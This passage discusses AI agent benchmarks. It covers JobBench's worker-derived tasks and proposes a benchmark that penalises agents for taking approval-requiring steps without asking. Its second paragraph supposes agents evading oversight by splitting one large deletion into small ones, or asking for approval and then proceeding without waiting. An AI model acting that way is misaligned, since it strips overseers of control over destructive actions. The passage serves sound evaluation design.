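Workers could also help choose the rules. *JobBench* (2026) tests agents on 130 tasks from 35 occupations, based on what workers said they would like to delegate. It is meant to shift AI developers' goal from replacing workers to enhancing their work. But it scores how well an agent completes each task alone, so it affects which tasks developers automate first without keeping a person involved in them. An employer could also use a capable agent on tasks that its workers wanted to keep.

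A benchmark for agents could include steps that need approval, just as HiL-Bench includes tasks with missing facts. An agent would fail the task if it took such a step without asking, even if the result was correct, and would lose points for asking about steps it already had permission to take. The guardrails in AutomationBench-AA are similar, but they give no credit for asking. An agent might try to avoid needing approval by splitting one large deletion into many small ones, so the grader would have to assess their combined effect. The simulated manager would also have to refuse some requests, because an agent that always received approval could learn to ask and then carry on without waiting for the reply.
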